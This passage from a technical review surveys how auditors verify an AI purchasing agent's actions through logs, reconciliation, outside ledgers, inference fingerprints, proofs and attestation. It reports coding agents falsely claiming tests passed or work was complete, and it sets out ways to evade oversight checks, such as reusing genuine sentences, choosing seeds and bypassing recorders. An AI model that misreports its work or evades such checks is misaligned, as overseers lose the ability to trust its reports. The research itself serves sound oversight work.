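In the original purchase, the firm owns the agent and also runs node A, so Sello has no outside operator to protect the firm from. Receipts still help if an intruder or a dishonest administrator has changed A's log, because neither has G's key. They also give the firm evidence in a dispute with the bank.

The receipts are much less useful to B or an outside auditor. Only the firm can decrypt them, so it can show the ones that suit it and hide the rest. An auditor who has the token can count the log entries for that token, but the firm may have used another token that she doesn't know about.

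She also can't rely on a decrypted copy, because G's signature covers the encrypted version. The firm would have to give her its private key, which decrypts all its receipts, or the one-time key that HPKE derived for that receipt. Figuera sketches an unimplemented extension in which the service also encrypts each receipt to a regulator, who could then read it without the firm's cooperation.

Confidentiality makes this hard to avoid. *From Conversations to Commitments* gives the example of an airline booking rooms for stranded passengers at three competing hotels. Each hotel may see only its own dealings with the airline, so only the airline can combine the records of all three. In the purchase, only the firm has all three of the order, the approval and the payment. Before shipping the cartridges, B could at least ask the bank for a separate receipt encrypted to B's own key.

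## Finding actions that were never recorded

Showing that a log is complete is harder than showing that its entries are intact. A's log may lack a payment that the harness never wrote down, even if the firm chains the log, gets seven witnesses to cosign it and opens it to the auditing nodes. PeerReview can catch such an omission only because the node at the other end keeps its own log.

Finding unrecorded actions matters most when somebody makes a claim about everything an agent did. Suppose the firm tells its auditor that a manager approved every payment the agent made in September. It gives her A's log for the month, which lists 40 payments, each with an approval. The hashes and signatures are all valid.

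### Two histories, one log

Zhao and colleagues prove that such a log can never support the claim. They start from these premises:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that it did not take.
- An independent writer, such as a gateway that another team runs, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can't alter those records.
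- A "world" is one possible history of the period, including all its records, in which both kinds of writer behave as described.
- The auditor follows a sound rule. From the records alone, it returns "supported" only if the claim is true and "contradicted" only if it is false. Otherwise it returns "undecidable".

Suppose that in one case the agent made 40 payments and a manager approved them all. In another, it made the same 40 payments plus one that nobody approved, and the harness left the extra payment out of A's log. The log is identical in both cases, so the rule must give the same verdict in both. The only sound verdict is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

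Anyone can construct the second world for any log by adding an unapproved payment that the harness does not record. A sound rule that uses only the firm's records can therefore never return "supported". Signatures and checkpoints do not change this, because the unrecorded payment alters none of the entries they cover, so W1 to W7 would cosign the same checkpoint in both worlds.

The approvals have the same problem. If only the harness records them, the log could look the same even if the manager had approved nothing.

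The proof is valid, but its standard is strict, since a sound rule must never be wrong. Zhao and colleagues do not consider the approach of financial auditors, who accept a small risk of error and often test samples. An auditor who knows the harness well might reasonably consider a 41st payment unlikely. But she would have to base that opinion on her knowledge of the harness, because the log would look the same whether or not the payment was made.

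### Refuting the claim takes one payment

Suppose the auditor finds a payment of €2,300 in both A's log and G's. The approval server, which another team runs, has a complete log for the period, with no approval for that payment. Given these records, the claim must be false, so she can return "contradicted" without looking at any other payment.

To return "supported", she needs a record that would have contained any unapproved payment. G's log would be such a record if it is complete for September and the agent had no other way to pay. She would then have to match every payment in it to an approval.

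A claim about "every" action is easier to refute than to support, but refuting it here still requires one complete log. If the approval server had lost part of its log, the verdict would return to "undecidable". A firm with something to hide could therefore benefit from a storage failure. Zhao and colleagues reduce this benefit a little by reporting a lost log as a record-keeping failure, separately from the verdict.

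### Does the audited party only omit?

Language models regularly report work they have not done, so the premise that the audited party never invents an action is questionable. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the logs of their tool calls in real developers' sessions. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched through the test files. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposed change to a shared program), but the log contained no command that would have created one.

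Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 such claims by hand and found supporting actions for 36. They sampled only claims that simple matching rules could not settle, so this rate does not apply to all claims. They avoid calling the unsupported claims fabrications because the agent "may well have believed" what it wrote, though the effect for an auditor is much the same.

The errors tend to favour the agent. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, the records contradicted nine of the builders' final reports, all of which claimed the work was complete, and none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. Developers now measure the problem themselves. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 5 models includes scores for "false completion claims" and that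 OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success".

Sometimes an agent did act, but its report exaggerates what the action achieved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported "Done" after 225 tests passed and it pushed its changes to a shared repository. The pull request tracked a different repository, so the person who requested the work didn't receive it.

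The harness's code normally writes a log entry when it carries out a tool call. If the operator is honest, it is fairly safe to assume that an action recorded this way took place. That assumption is much less safe for the model's own reports of its actions, which the harness usually saves in the same file. If the model writes "I have paid the carrier €620", the log will contain that sentence whether or not any money moved.

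The main result holds without the premise. A firm that can invent entries as well as omit them has more ways to produce the same log, so its own records still can't support the claim. But the refutation becomes weaker. A violation that appears only in A's log might be invented, so the auditor would also need G's record of the payment.

The premise matters more for claims that the agent did something. Suppose the firm says the agent checked every supplier against a sanctions list before paying. An invented entry for a check would support that claim, so the auditor should ask the service that provides the list for its own record of the agent's queries.

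### Reconciling 40 payments with 41

The auditor now gets G's list for September, which has 41 payments, one more than A's log. She matches the entries one by one and finds that 39 appear on both lists, two appear only on G's, and one appears only on A's. If she had compared only the totals, she might have concluded that one payment was missing from A's log instead of two.

This comparison is called reconciliation, and it has to run in both directions. An auditor looks for each payment from A's list in G's list to test whether it took place, and for each payment from G's list in A's list to test whether A recorded it. If the auditor had worked only from A's list, she would have found one discrepancy and missed the other two.

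| Unmatched entry | Innocent explanation | Culpable explanation | What would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in G: a second €4,800 to B | The harness got no reply and sent the instruction again | Somebody ordered a second payment and deleted its entry | The model vendor's copies, which contain one request if the harness merely retried |
| Only in G: €1,250 to a consultancy | An employee used the agent's bank account login to pay a bill | The agent paid outside its logged path, or somebody deleted the entry | A field in G's log that identifies the software or device behind each instruction |
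| Only in A: €620 to a carrier on 30 September | G processed the payment on 1 October | The harness recorded a payment that never happened, or the bank is hiding one | G's list for October, and then the carrier's account |

The firm's claim may be false even if the duplicate has an innocent explanation. The manager approved only one of the two €4,800 instructions that A signed, so the duplicate contradicts the claim if the approval server's log is complete.

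The consultancy payment doesn't contradict the claim yet, because the auditor can't tell whether the agent made it. Zhao and colleagues give a similar case, in which a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account but the agent's signed log contains only three. The agent might have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log might have dropped it, or a person might have used the account. They treat the case as undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending software, shows who sent the fourth email.

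If A never lists a payment that wasn't made and G records every payment that passes through it, then a carrier payment that is missing from G's October list too must have gone by some other route. In practice, the auditor should also consider that one of these premises may be false, either because the model reported a payment it never made or because the bank's list is wrong. She can ask the carrier whether the money arrived.

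Each entry should match only one entry on the other list. A's log has one payment of €4,800 to B, and G's has two. If the auditor's program checks only whether each of G's payments has a counterpart in A's log with the same payee and amount, the single entry will match both, and the program will miss the duplicate. If A and G both record a unique number for each payment, the program can avoid this error and depend less on clocks that differ by a few minutes.

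The lists must also count the same kind of event. If A counts instructions and G counts debits, every rejected payment will look like a discrepancy. G's list must be complete too. The auditor can't assume that receipts from a public log are complete, because a log in Sello can withhold some of the receipts it holds.

Nian and colleagues define an action coverage rate, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Measured against G's list, A's rate is 39 out of 41, or about 95%. The firm could not have calculated this from its own log, because it would not have known about the other two payments. The rate does not measure the quality of the entries. A log that lists every payment but omits the payees would score 100%, so Nian and colleagues separately measure how many of the required fields each entry contains.

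### The Hearsay experiments

In *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues test what an auditor can learn with and without a second list. None of the sixteen agent frameworks they audited kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, though three had an append-only log and one of those also had a checksum. Language models did the audit by reading the source code. A model from a second vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found that none passed.

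In the experiments, five of these frameworks worked on 14 coding tasks. In one test, Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and made aider falsify its own record as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out one of the model's replies. In another 14, it added a statement that every test had passed, which the model had never written. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

They then tested whether careful readers would do better. They removed, changed or added one entry in each of 115 records, then asked three language models and a panel of people whether each copy had been altered.

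| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Clean records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

These rates are for well-disguised alterations. Dai and colleagues revised their method until a strong model could no longer reliably tell an altered record from the original when shown both.

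Omissions were particularly hard for the models to notice. Asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest records. DeepSeek objected to 8 of the 14, but also to 11 of 14 honest records. A missing reply can leave clues in the surrounding text, so the same-records argument does not quite apply here, but the models could not use those clues. They were much better at spotting the invented sentence, which Claude flagged in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11.

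The three models reading the unaltered records identified the fault in the program in 74% to 91% of runs. They also overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence came from anything beyond the agent's own words. A reader can therefore give the auditor a correct and confident account of a run without being able to tell her whether the record is complete.

### How the outside ledger works

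Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second record, which they call a ledger, written outside the harness. It works as follows:

1. A proxy between the harness and the model vendor copies every request and every reply.
2. A monitor on the machine records each program that starts, each file that changes and, in later tests, whether each program reported success or failure when it ended.
3. Both write to a database that accepts only additions. Its rows form hash chains, and a public service timestamps the latest hash.
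4. After the run, a checking program splits the harness's own record into units, such as one message from the model or one tool's output. It reports any unit that is not in the ledger, which means that the harness added or changed it.
5. The program then looks in the harness's record for each unit that passed between the harness and the model. It reports any that are missing as omissions.

The program does the same reconciliation as the auditor, but with text instead of payments. It compares exact wording, so nobody has to judge whether a passage looks suspicious.

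| Test | Alterations reported | Clean records with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Three harnesses with a GPT-5.5 model, rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Five harnesses with a DeepSeek model, records not used to write the rules | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 under the exemptions named beforehand |

The first row is the stronger evidence because the researchers committed to all the rules before the GPT-5.5 test. Harnesses legitimately write some text that never reaches the model, and the program needs exemptions for it. In the DeepSeek test, the researchers wrote some of those exemptions after seeing the records, so the single false alarm makes the method look more accurate than it is. The rules behind the GPT-5.5 test's zero false alarms were still strict enough to detect mismatches. When the researchers compared each of the 199 clean records from the two tests with the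 ledger of a different task, the program flagged all of them.

The ledger also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, rejected replies that contained several tool calls at once, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5, 19 of its 28 records lacked calls that the model had made. SWE-agent never carried out the rejected calls, so they were not actions in the sense used here, and a payment log would not have omitted any payments as a result. But the equivalent record on node A would not show that the model had tried to make three payments at once.

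### What the ledger missed

The two misses in the GPT-5.5 test were an omitted unit and a test result changed from failed to passed. The changed result was the last output of its run, which the harness never sent back to the model, so it did not pass through the proxy. In the DeepSeek test, the program missed one omission and five inventions. Three of the inventions duplicated text already in the ledger, and two were in parts of the record that the rules did not cover.

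Dai and colleagues then gave a language model the rules and asked it to invent entries that would pass. All 65 of its attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence passed, because the program checked only whether the sentence was somewhere in the ledger. A stricter version allows each ledger entry to match only once. After a one-line repair, it caught all 50 attempts in the second round. However, it raised false alarms on 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

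A harness can also give the model false results. In another test, the researchers made the harness replace failed test results with passing ones before any results reached the model or the record. The proxy recorded the false results because the harness had sent them to the model. The monitor on the machine recorded that the test program had failed, which revealed the substitution in all 11 runs where there was a failure to replace. For the purchase, a proxy in front of the model vendor would likewise record whatever A sent the model about the payment. Only G, or a recorder between A and G, could show what happened to the money.

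All the experiments used short coding tasks, and Dai and colleagues ran the harnesses, made the alterations and kept the ledger themselves. The results show that the comparison works when an honest party keeps the second record, but the experiments didn't test whether a firm with €4,800 at stake would keep it honestly.

The model vendor's copies provide some protection against a dishonest operator, but they may be incomplete. The vendor returned all the calls for the three harnesses in the main test, but only 192 of 268 for one of the two harnesses the researchers added later and 234 of 316 for the other.

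### A second writer can sit on the same machine

A second writer is a party that records the same actions but is outside the first writer's control. In the Hearsay experiments, the second writer was a proxy on the same machine as the harness. The harness could reach the proxy only through a local connection, and the operating system prevented the harness from bypassing the proxy or changing the ledger.

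The earlier runs lacked this protection. Each of the five harnesses had inherited a database login that would have let it add rows in the monitor's name, though none did so. For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues gave the harness and the monitor separate logins and blocked every network route except the proxy. These changes made the second writer more independent without moving it to another machine.

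Storing the log far away helps much less by itself. If A sends its log to a server in another country, the server will only have a copy of what the harness wrote, so any action the harness left out will be missing there too. The seven witnesses belong to outside parties, but they would also miss a payment that the harness never logged.

| Record | Where it is | Can it reveal a payment that the harness omitted? | Can it reveal one that the firm wants to hide? |
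|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of A's log | Another country | No | No |
| Cosigned checkpoints | Seven outside nodes | No | No |
| Log of a proxy between A and the bank | Node A, under a separate login | Yes, if the payment went through the proxy | No, because the firm can alter the log |
| G's payment list | The bank | Yes, if the payment went through G | Yes, if the bank is honest |

Whether a writer counts as independent therefore depends on whose conduct is in question. In Zhao and colleagues' email case, the IT department's mail gateway is independent of the team that runs the agent, which is enough for the firm's own auditor if she trusts the department. If the supplier questions the firm's conduct, the gateway is not independent, because it belongs to the firm being audited. Measuring the independence of outside nodes is a separate question.

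Zhao and colleagues recommend that every deployment name a second writer for each class of important action and routinely compare the two records. For the purchasing agent, G could be the second writer for payments and B for orders. The second record needs only the fields being compared, so the firm would not have to share its prompts. The overhead also looks modest. In the Hearsay experiments, the proxy added about a millisecond per call, and the ledger took up 2.8 times as much space as the records it checked, or about 1.1 times without its redundant copies.

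### Actions that bypass every recorder

If the agent has the number of a company card from another bank, it can buy cartridges on a website without going through G. If it can run programs, it can start one that opens its own connection to a payment service. Neither payment would appear in G's list, and unless the harness recorded that step in A's log, reconciling A with G would show no discrepancy.

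The same-records argument applies here too, with G's list among the records that stay the same. The auditor can respond by narrowing the claim, though the firm would presumably prefer to advertise the broader one. G's log can support "a manager approved every payment from this account in September", but not "a manager approved every payment the agent made".

The other response is to close the unrecorded routes. In the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the proxy was the only way out of the harness's network, and no outside connection succeeded. Inspecting and testing such a restriction is easier for an auditor than searching for payments that left no record. The restriction is harder to impose on a purchasing agent, which has to reach many suppliers' websites.

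Even then, a recorder can copy a message without anyone recognising the action in it. The agent could ask B to pay a third party and add the amount to its next invoice. The proxy would record the request, but a program that searches for payment instructions sent to G would miss it.

The auditor can sometimes find an unrecorded action through its effects. A payment by any route lowers the balance of some account, so she can check whether the recorded payments and receipts explain the change in the balance of every account the firm owns. She can also count the cartridges in the warehouse and compare the total with the stock records. But if the agent uses an unrecorded route to send one supplier's prices to another, these checks won't detect it, because the firm still has the prices and its balances and stock counts still match its records.

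## Checking that the recorded model and software produced the action

Suppose the auditor has reconciled the lists, and all the records of order 7114 match. She knows that node A ordered 200 cartridges from B, but not what wrote the order. The firm says its approved model read the stock figures, followed the purchasing policy and chose this supplier. But an employee could have typed the order into the harness, or the model vendor could have used a cheaper model than the one the firm pays for. The records on A, B and G might look the same in all these cases.

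A verifier could have another node rerun the computation, ask for a mathematical proof that it was done correctly, or rely on hardware that signs a statement about the software it is running.

### Rerunning the harness and the model

As in PeerReview, the auditor can run her own copy of the harness and feed it the model's replies from the log. Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls this mocked replay and tested it on ten agent runs. None of the replays contacted a live model, but only two finished, because NovaFabric did not yet supply the recorded tool outputs as well.

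Those outputs have to come from the record. If the auditor's copy requested the price from B again, it might get a different price and take different steps from then on. If it contacted G again, it would pay another €4,800.

This checks only the harness. To check the model, the auditor gives her own copy of it the recorded input and compares its reply with the one in the log. For that, the log needs:

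| Item | Why she needs it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds | A vendor can change the weights without changing the model's name |
| The exact input, as the software assembled it | Software often adds text to what the user or harness wrote |
| The random seed and sampling settings | They affect which words the software picks |
| Number format, software versions and type of chip | Each can change how the computer rounds |
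| Every tool output the model saw | It is part of the model's next input |

The second item is easy to get wrong. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the standard template for one Llama model inserts the current date into the prompt. When their tests ran over two calendar days, the date change alone altered the outputs for up to 37.6% of prompts, which looked like a hardware problem.

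### Why the same model gives different replies

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the software usually makes a random choice weighted by these scores. If the auditor has the seed, she can reproduce the random numbers. The software can instead always take the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding and needs no random numbers.

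Even greedy decoding doesn't guarantee the same reply, because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits. It calculates 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. The graphics chips (GPUs) that run language models add up thousands of products for each result, in an order that depends on the type of chip and the number of requests they are processing together. The firm's agent might therefore get a different reply because someone else sent a request at the same moment.

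These differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have almost the same score. The model then generates every later token from different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt on the same software produced 80 different outputs. Cooper and colleagues cite another in which reasoning models' outputs diverged across 12 hardware and software set-ups within about 100 tokens on essentially every maths problem.

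An auditor who insisted on an identical reply would therefore accuse honest firms.

### Making the replies repeatable

One solution is to control everything that affects rounding. *EigenAI* (2026) fixes the software and driver versions. Outputs then matched bit for bit in every test on the same type of GPU, even on different machines. They never matched between Nvidia's A100 and H100, so the auditor would need the same type of chip as the operator. Faulty memory also caused differences until the testers made sure error correction was on.

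ReproFuse, the system Cooper and colleagues built, fixes the order of additions in the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. It also avoids the chips' specialised matrix circuits, because their rounding varies between generations and Nvidia does not document it. These layers produced identical outputs on three types of GPU. The rest of the model still runs on ordinary code whose results could differ between chips. ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, an earlier method that makes differences rare without eliminating them.

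*LLM-42* (2026) lets the server generate tokens at normal speed, then replays them in fixed-size blocks and rolls back whenever the replay produces different tokens. Only requests that need a repeatable reply require this extra work. But as Cooper and colleagues note, different types of GPU can still produce different tokens.

If the operator and the auditor both used such a system on matching hardware, the auditor could rerun the model once and compare hashes. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to still be necessary because providers use many kinds of chips and software.

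### Fingerprints of the computation

TOPLOC, a method from 2025, tolerates small numerical differences. As the model generates a reply, the provider records the positions and values of the 128 largest numbers in the model's final hidden layer, the last internal results before the model scores the tokens. A checker runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the numbers. Checking is faster than generating the text because the model can process all the tokens in parallel.

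*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC to train a model partly on computers that the project did not control, and reports that checking was up to 100 times faster than generating. The checkers can test a random sample of the work, with rewards for valid batches and penalties for invalid ones. Since contributors don't know which batches will be tested, they have a reason to do all the work properly.

A fingerprint does not show that the model wrote the text. An employee at the firm could type "Order 200 cartridges from B", run the approved model over that sentence and record the resulting numbers. The fingerprint would be genuine. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a fingerprint shows only that the text and the numbers are consistent. (*INTELLECT-2* has separate checks on sampling for this reason.)

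### Checking the tokens with a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues' own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of tokens. It relies on a common way of sampling, in which the software uses the seed to generate a random number g for each possible token. It multiplies g by the temperature T, a setting for how random the replies should be, adds the token's logit ℓ, and picks the token with the highest total. The checker does the same with her own copy of the model and computes

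gap = (ℓ_v + T·g_v) − (ℓ_r + T·g_r)

where v is the token she gets and r is the token in the record.

Suppose the next token is the name of a supplier, and T is 1. The checker's model computes a logit of 2.0 for supplier B and 1.5 for supplier C. The random numbers generated from the seed are 0.1 for B and 0.9 for C. The totals are 2.1 for B and 2.4 for C, so the model should have chosen C. The gap is 0.3 if the log records B and zero if it records C. Rounding can cause a small gap, so the checker averages the gaps over many tokens. In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest machines.

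Someone other than the firm must choose the seed. Otherwise, if the model would name B once in 20 attempts, a firm that wanted B could try about 20 seeds and keep one that produced B.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models on 2,000 prompts, which gave about a million tokens per model in each of nine set-ups. The honest set-ups varied the type of GPU, how several GPUs shared the work, and the software. In the dishonest ones, the provider stored the weights in 4-bit numbers to save money, compressed the model's working memory, raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, or used the wrong seed.

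The method was scored by AUC, where 1 means it separates honest from dishonest batches perfectly and 0.5 is chance, counting only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. On the two smaller models, detecting the compressed memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On the largest model, the average gap could reliably reveal the change in temperature when the checker had the same hardware and software as the provider, but not when the honest set-ups included different GPUs.

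A simpler test needs no seed and measures the probability the model assigns to the recorded text. But a provider with a compressed model could adjust the temperature until the average probability looked right. This made the test little better than chance but did not defeat Token-DiFR.

Karvonen and colleagues also developed a fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, which detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. In the hardest case, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to reach an AUC of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 32. Activation-DiFR checks the model's arithmetic but not its choice of tokens, so the employee with the typed order could pass this check too.

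### One order among thousands of tokens

The cartridge order might be only 50 tokens long. From a Token-DiFR check on thousands of tokens, the auditor can learn whether the firm generally used the approved model in September, but not whether the model wrote order 7114. If somebody changed one token in the order, such as B to C, that token might have a large gap, but an average over the month would hide it, so she should also look at the largest gaps. Karvonen and colleagues found that statistics that give more weight to rare, large gaps were better at catching occasional sampling errors.

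At a 1% false-alarm rate, an auditor who tested one batch a day from an honest firm would wrongly flag it three or four times a year, so auditors should investigate a flag further before accusing a firm.

Checking costs little, because a checker can test a random sample and running a model costs a few dollars per million tokens. Access is harder because the checker needs the weights, so neither B nor the auditor can use these methods on a closed model unless the vendor cooperates. They can already check an open model with greedy decoding, which needs no seed. But a dishonest provider could use the right model for greedy requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

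### What a proof of inference costs

With a cryptographic proof, a verifier can check an output without rerunning the model. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash. With each reply, it supplies a proof that a model with those weights produced the output from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without the weights, and a zero-knowledge proof also keeps them secret.

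Until recently, this was far too slow. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's figures, that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which proves about 110 tokens per second for the same model, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that reveals some information about the weights but proves more about the reply.

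| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second, in batches | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Extra GPU time | 72 to 94 times ordinary inference | 41 to 50 times its own inference |
| Size of proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
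| Secret weights | Protected | Would leak after about 20,000 proofs |
| Random sampling | Not covered | Covered |

The figures for extra time have different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is more efficient. Solberg puts the price of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. Proving one such request for each of the firm's 40 payments in September would cost about $2.56, which is little compared with the €4,800 at stake in one of them.

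Both systems prove statements about a whole-number version of the model, so the proof describes the agent's order only if the agent runs that version. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same greedy token as the ordinary model at only 86.3% of positions. Its versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, and a purchasing agent's instructions and supplier data could easily exceed that. Solberg also notes that, by default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after the given text. An optional setting checks a whole reply, but by a looser standard, and it still accepts a truncated reply as a complete, shorter one. Sable covers every token and where the model stopped, and it takes its seed from a number the client supplies.

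Some faster methods provide a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider records the steps of the computation in a Merkle tree and reveals randomly chosen paths through those steps. Proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but a dishonest provider has some chance of escaping detection because the method checks only a sample.

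*Maverick* (2026), which shares its name with the Llama model, lets the client check the server's matrix multiplications as the reply arrives, without adding to the server's work. For the 400-billion-parameter model, the client stores 3.3 GB of data instead of about 400 GB of weights. This would suit a firm that wants to check its model vendor, but B would have to trust the firm's report of the result because the firm does the checking.

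Even a perfect proof covers only the model. If the model wrote an order for 200 cartridges and the harness sent B an order for 2,000, the proof would still be valid.

### How attestation works

Attestation can cover the harness too. Suppose the firm runs the harness in an enclave, a protected area of A that even the machine's administrator can't read or change. Before B accepts an order, the two nodes do the following:

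1. As the harness starts, A's processor hashes its code and settings. This hash is the measurement.
2. The harness generates a pair of keys inside the enclave.
3. B sends A a new random number, so that A can't reuse an old report.
4. The processor produces a report with the measurement, the harness's public key and B's random number. It signs the report with a private key that the hardware holds and other software can't read.
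5. A verifier, which could be B itself or a service that B trusts, checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the measurement with a list of approved versions.

The harness then signs its orders with its own private key, which never leaves the enclave. B can therefore link order 7114 to the approved software. An employee who typed an order into a different program would not have the key.

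The measurement covers the purchasing policy only if it includes the policy file. Covering the model requires a separate attestation from the machine that runs it, and the attested code must hash the weights as it loads them. If a vendor runs the model, the vendor has to provide that attestation. Anthropic has published an outline of such a system, called Confidential Inference, but describes it as an early sketch that may not lead to a product.

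Attestation works with random sampling and long inputs, and nobody has to repeat the computation. But a measurement is only a hash, so it is useful to B only if someone B trusts has examined the code and published the hash of the approved version.

### TRACE

*Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence (TRACE)* is an attempt to standardise such evidence for AI agents. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation announced that it would provide vendor-neutral governance for the specification (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

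A TRACE record links the environment in which an agent ran to its software, the policies that applied, the classification of its data and the tools it used. It combines existing internet standards, including one for the format of the signed claims and another for the roles of the machine that produces the evidence, the verifier and the party that relies on the result. The record can also go into a SCITT transparency log. The hardware protection comes from AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the cloud provider's administrators can't read it.

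For the purchase, B could ask for a TRACE record showing that the approved harness ran under the policy the firm had agreed to. The shared format would help most if B had hundreds of customers using different cloud providers, because B could check all their records the same way.

The reference library had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of deployments could be far smaller.

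OPAQUE's chief executive claims that widespread use of TRACE would make it possible to limit what agents may do and to "prove what they actually did". The second part is too strong. The hardware can confirm which software was running, but that software produces the description of what the agent did.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

The duplicated payment would pass attestation just as it would pass PeerReview's replay, because the retry code was part of the approved harness. A measurement identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is free of mistakes. A measurement taken at the start also won't change if an intruder exploits a flaw in the running harness.

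The harness can also receive false inputs. If an employee changes the stock database to show no cartridges when there are 500 on the shelf, the approved model may reasonably order 200 more. Hidden text on a web page could similarly mislead the agent by telling it to prefer a certain supplier. The attested software would process and record either input correctly. Rerunning the model or proving its output would not detect either problem, because both methods take the recorded input as given. The auditor would have to count the cartridges or ask the party that supplied the data.

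Hardware is another weak point, particularly when the firm is under suspicion, because the firm owns node A and can open the case. If it extracted the processor's private key, it could sign a report for any software, and the verifier would accept the report until the manufacturer revoked the key. The manufacturer could also make a mistake or cooperate with the firm. Rerunning an open model on the auditor's own machine avoids this particular risk.

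Finally, an attestation covers only what happens inside the enclave. If the firm runs a second, unattested copy of the agent on a laptop with a company card, node A's report will be accurate but omit the laptop's actions. B and G can refuse instructions that lack a valid attestation, but a card payment to another supplier bypasses both.

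## Requiring agreement before an action is recorded or carried out

Most of the checks described so far take place after the action. By the time the auditor compared the two payment lists, G had already debited the second €4,800. The firm, the supplier and the bank could instead arrange that G pays nothing until several nodes have accepted the instruction. A faulty node would then need other nodes to accept its instruction before it could do any damage, but every legitimate payment would also have to wait for their acceptance.

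Nodes can agree that an instruction is the next entry in a shared log without agreeing that it is a good idea. Protocols for agreeing on log entries are much older than protocols for agreeing on whether an instruction is good, and they come with proofs.

### One log entry, four nodes

Early protocols for reaching agreement despite Byzantine faults were too slow for real use, or were safe only if messages arrived within a known time. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, describe one that avoids both problems. Suppose A, B, G and the auditing node R1 each keep a copy of a shared payment log, and at most one of them is faulty. One node, the primary, proposes the order of the entries. If G is the primary, entry 57 goes through these steps:

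1. The harness on A signs a request to pay B €4,800 and sends it to G.
2. G gives the request the number 57 and sends the other nodes a signed proposal, which contains that number and the request's hash.
3. A, B and R1 each check the signatures, and check that they have not already accepted a different request as entry 57. Each then sends all the others a signed "prepare" message with the same number and hash.
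4. A node that has the request, the proposal and matching prepare messages from two of A, B and R1 sends everyone a signed "commit" message.
5. A node that has matching commit messages from three of the four nodes, including itself, treats the entry as final. It acts on the entry after all the earlier ones.
6. The nodes reply to the harness, which accepts a result once two of them have sent the same one.

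If R1 is faulty and sends nothing, the other three nodes are enough. If G is faulty, it might propose the payment to B as entry 57 to some nodes and a payment to the carrier as entry 57 to others. Each version needs prepare messages from two of A, B and R1. No honest node sends one for both versions, so at most one version can succeed.

The second vote protects the entry if G is replaced as primary. When a request takes too long, the nodes move on to the next primary, which must start from signed reports from three of the four nodes. At least two honest nodes prepared any entry that became final, so at least one of the three reports comes from one of them, and the new primary can't drop the entry.

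In general, the protocol needs n ≥ 3f + 1 nodes to tolerate f faulty ones, the same bound as for the witnesses, and 2f + 1 of the n nodes must commit.

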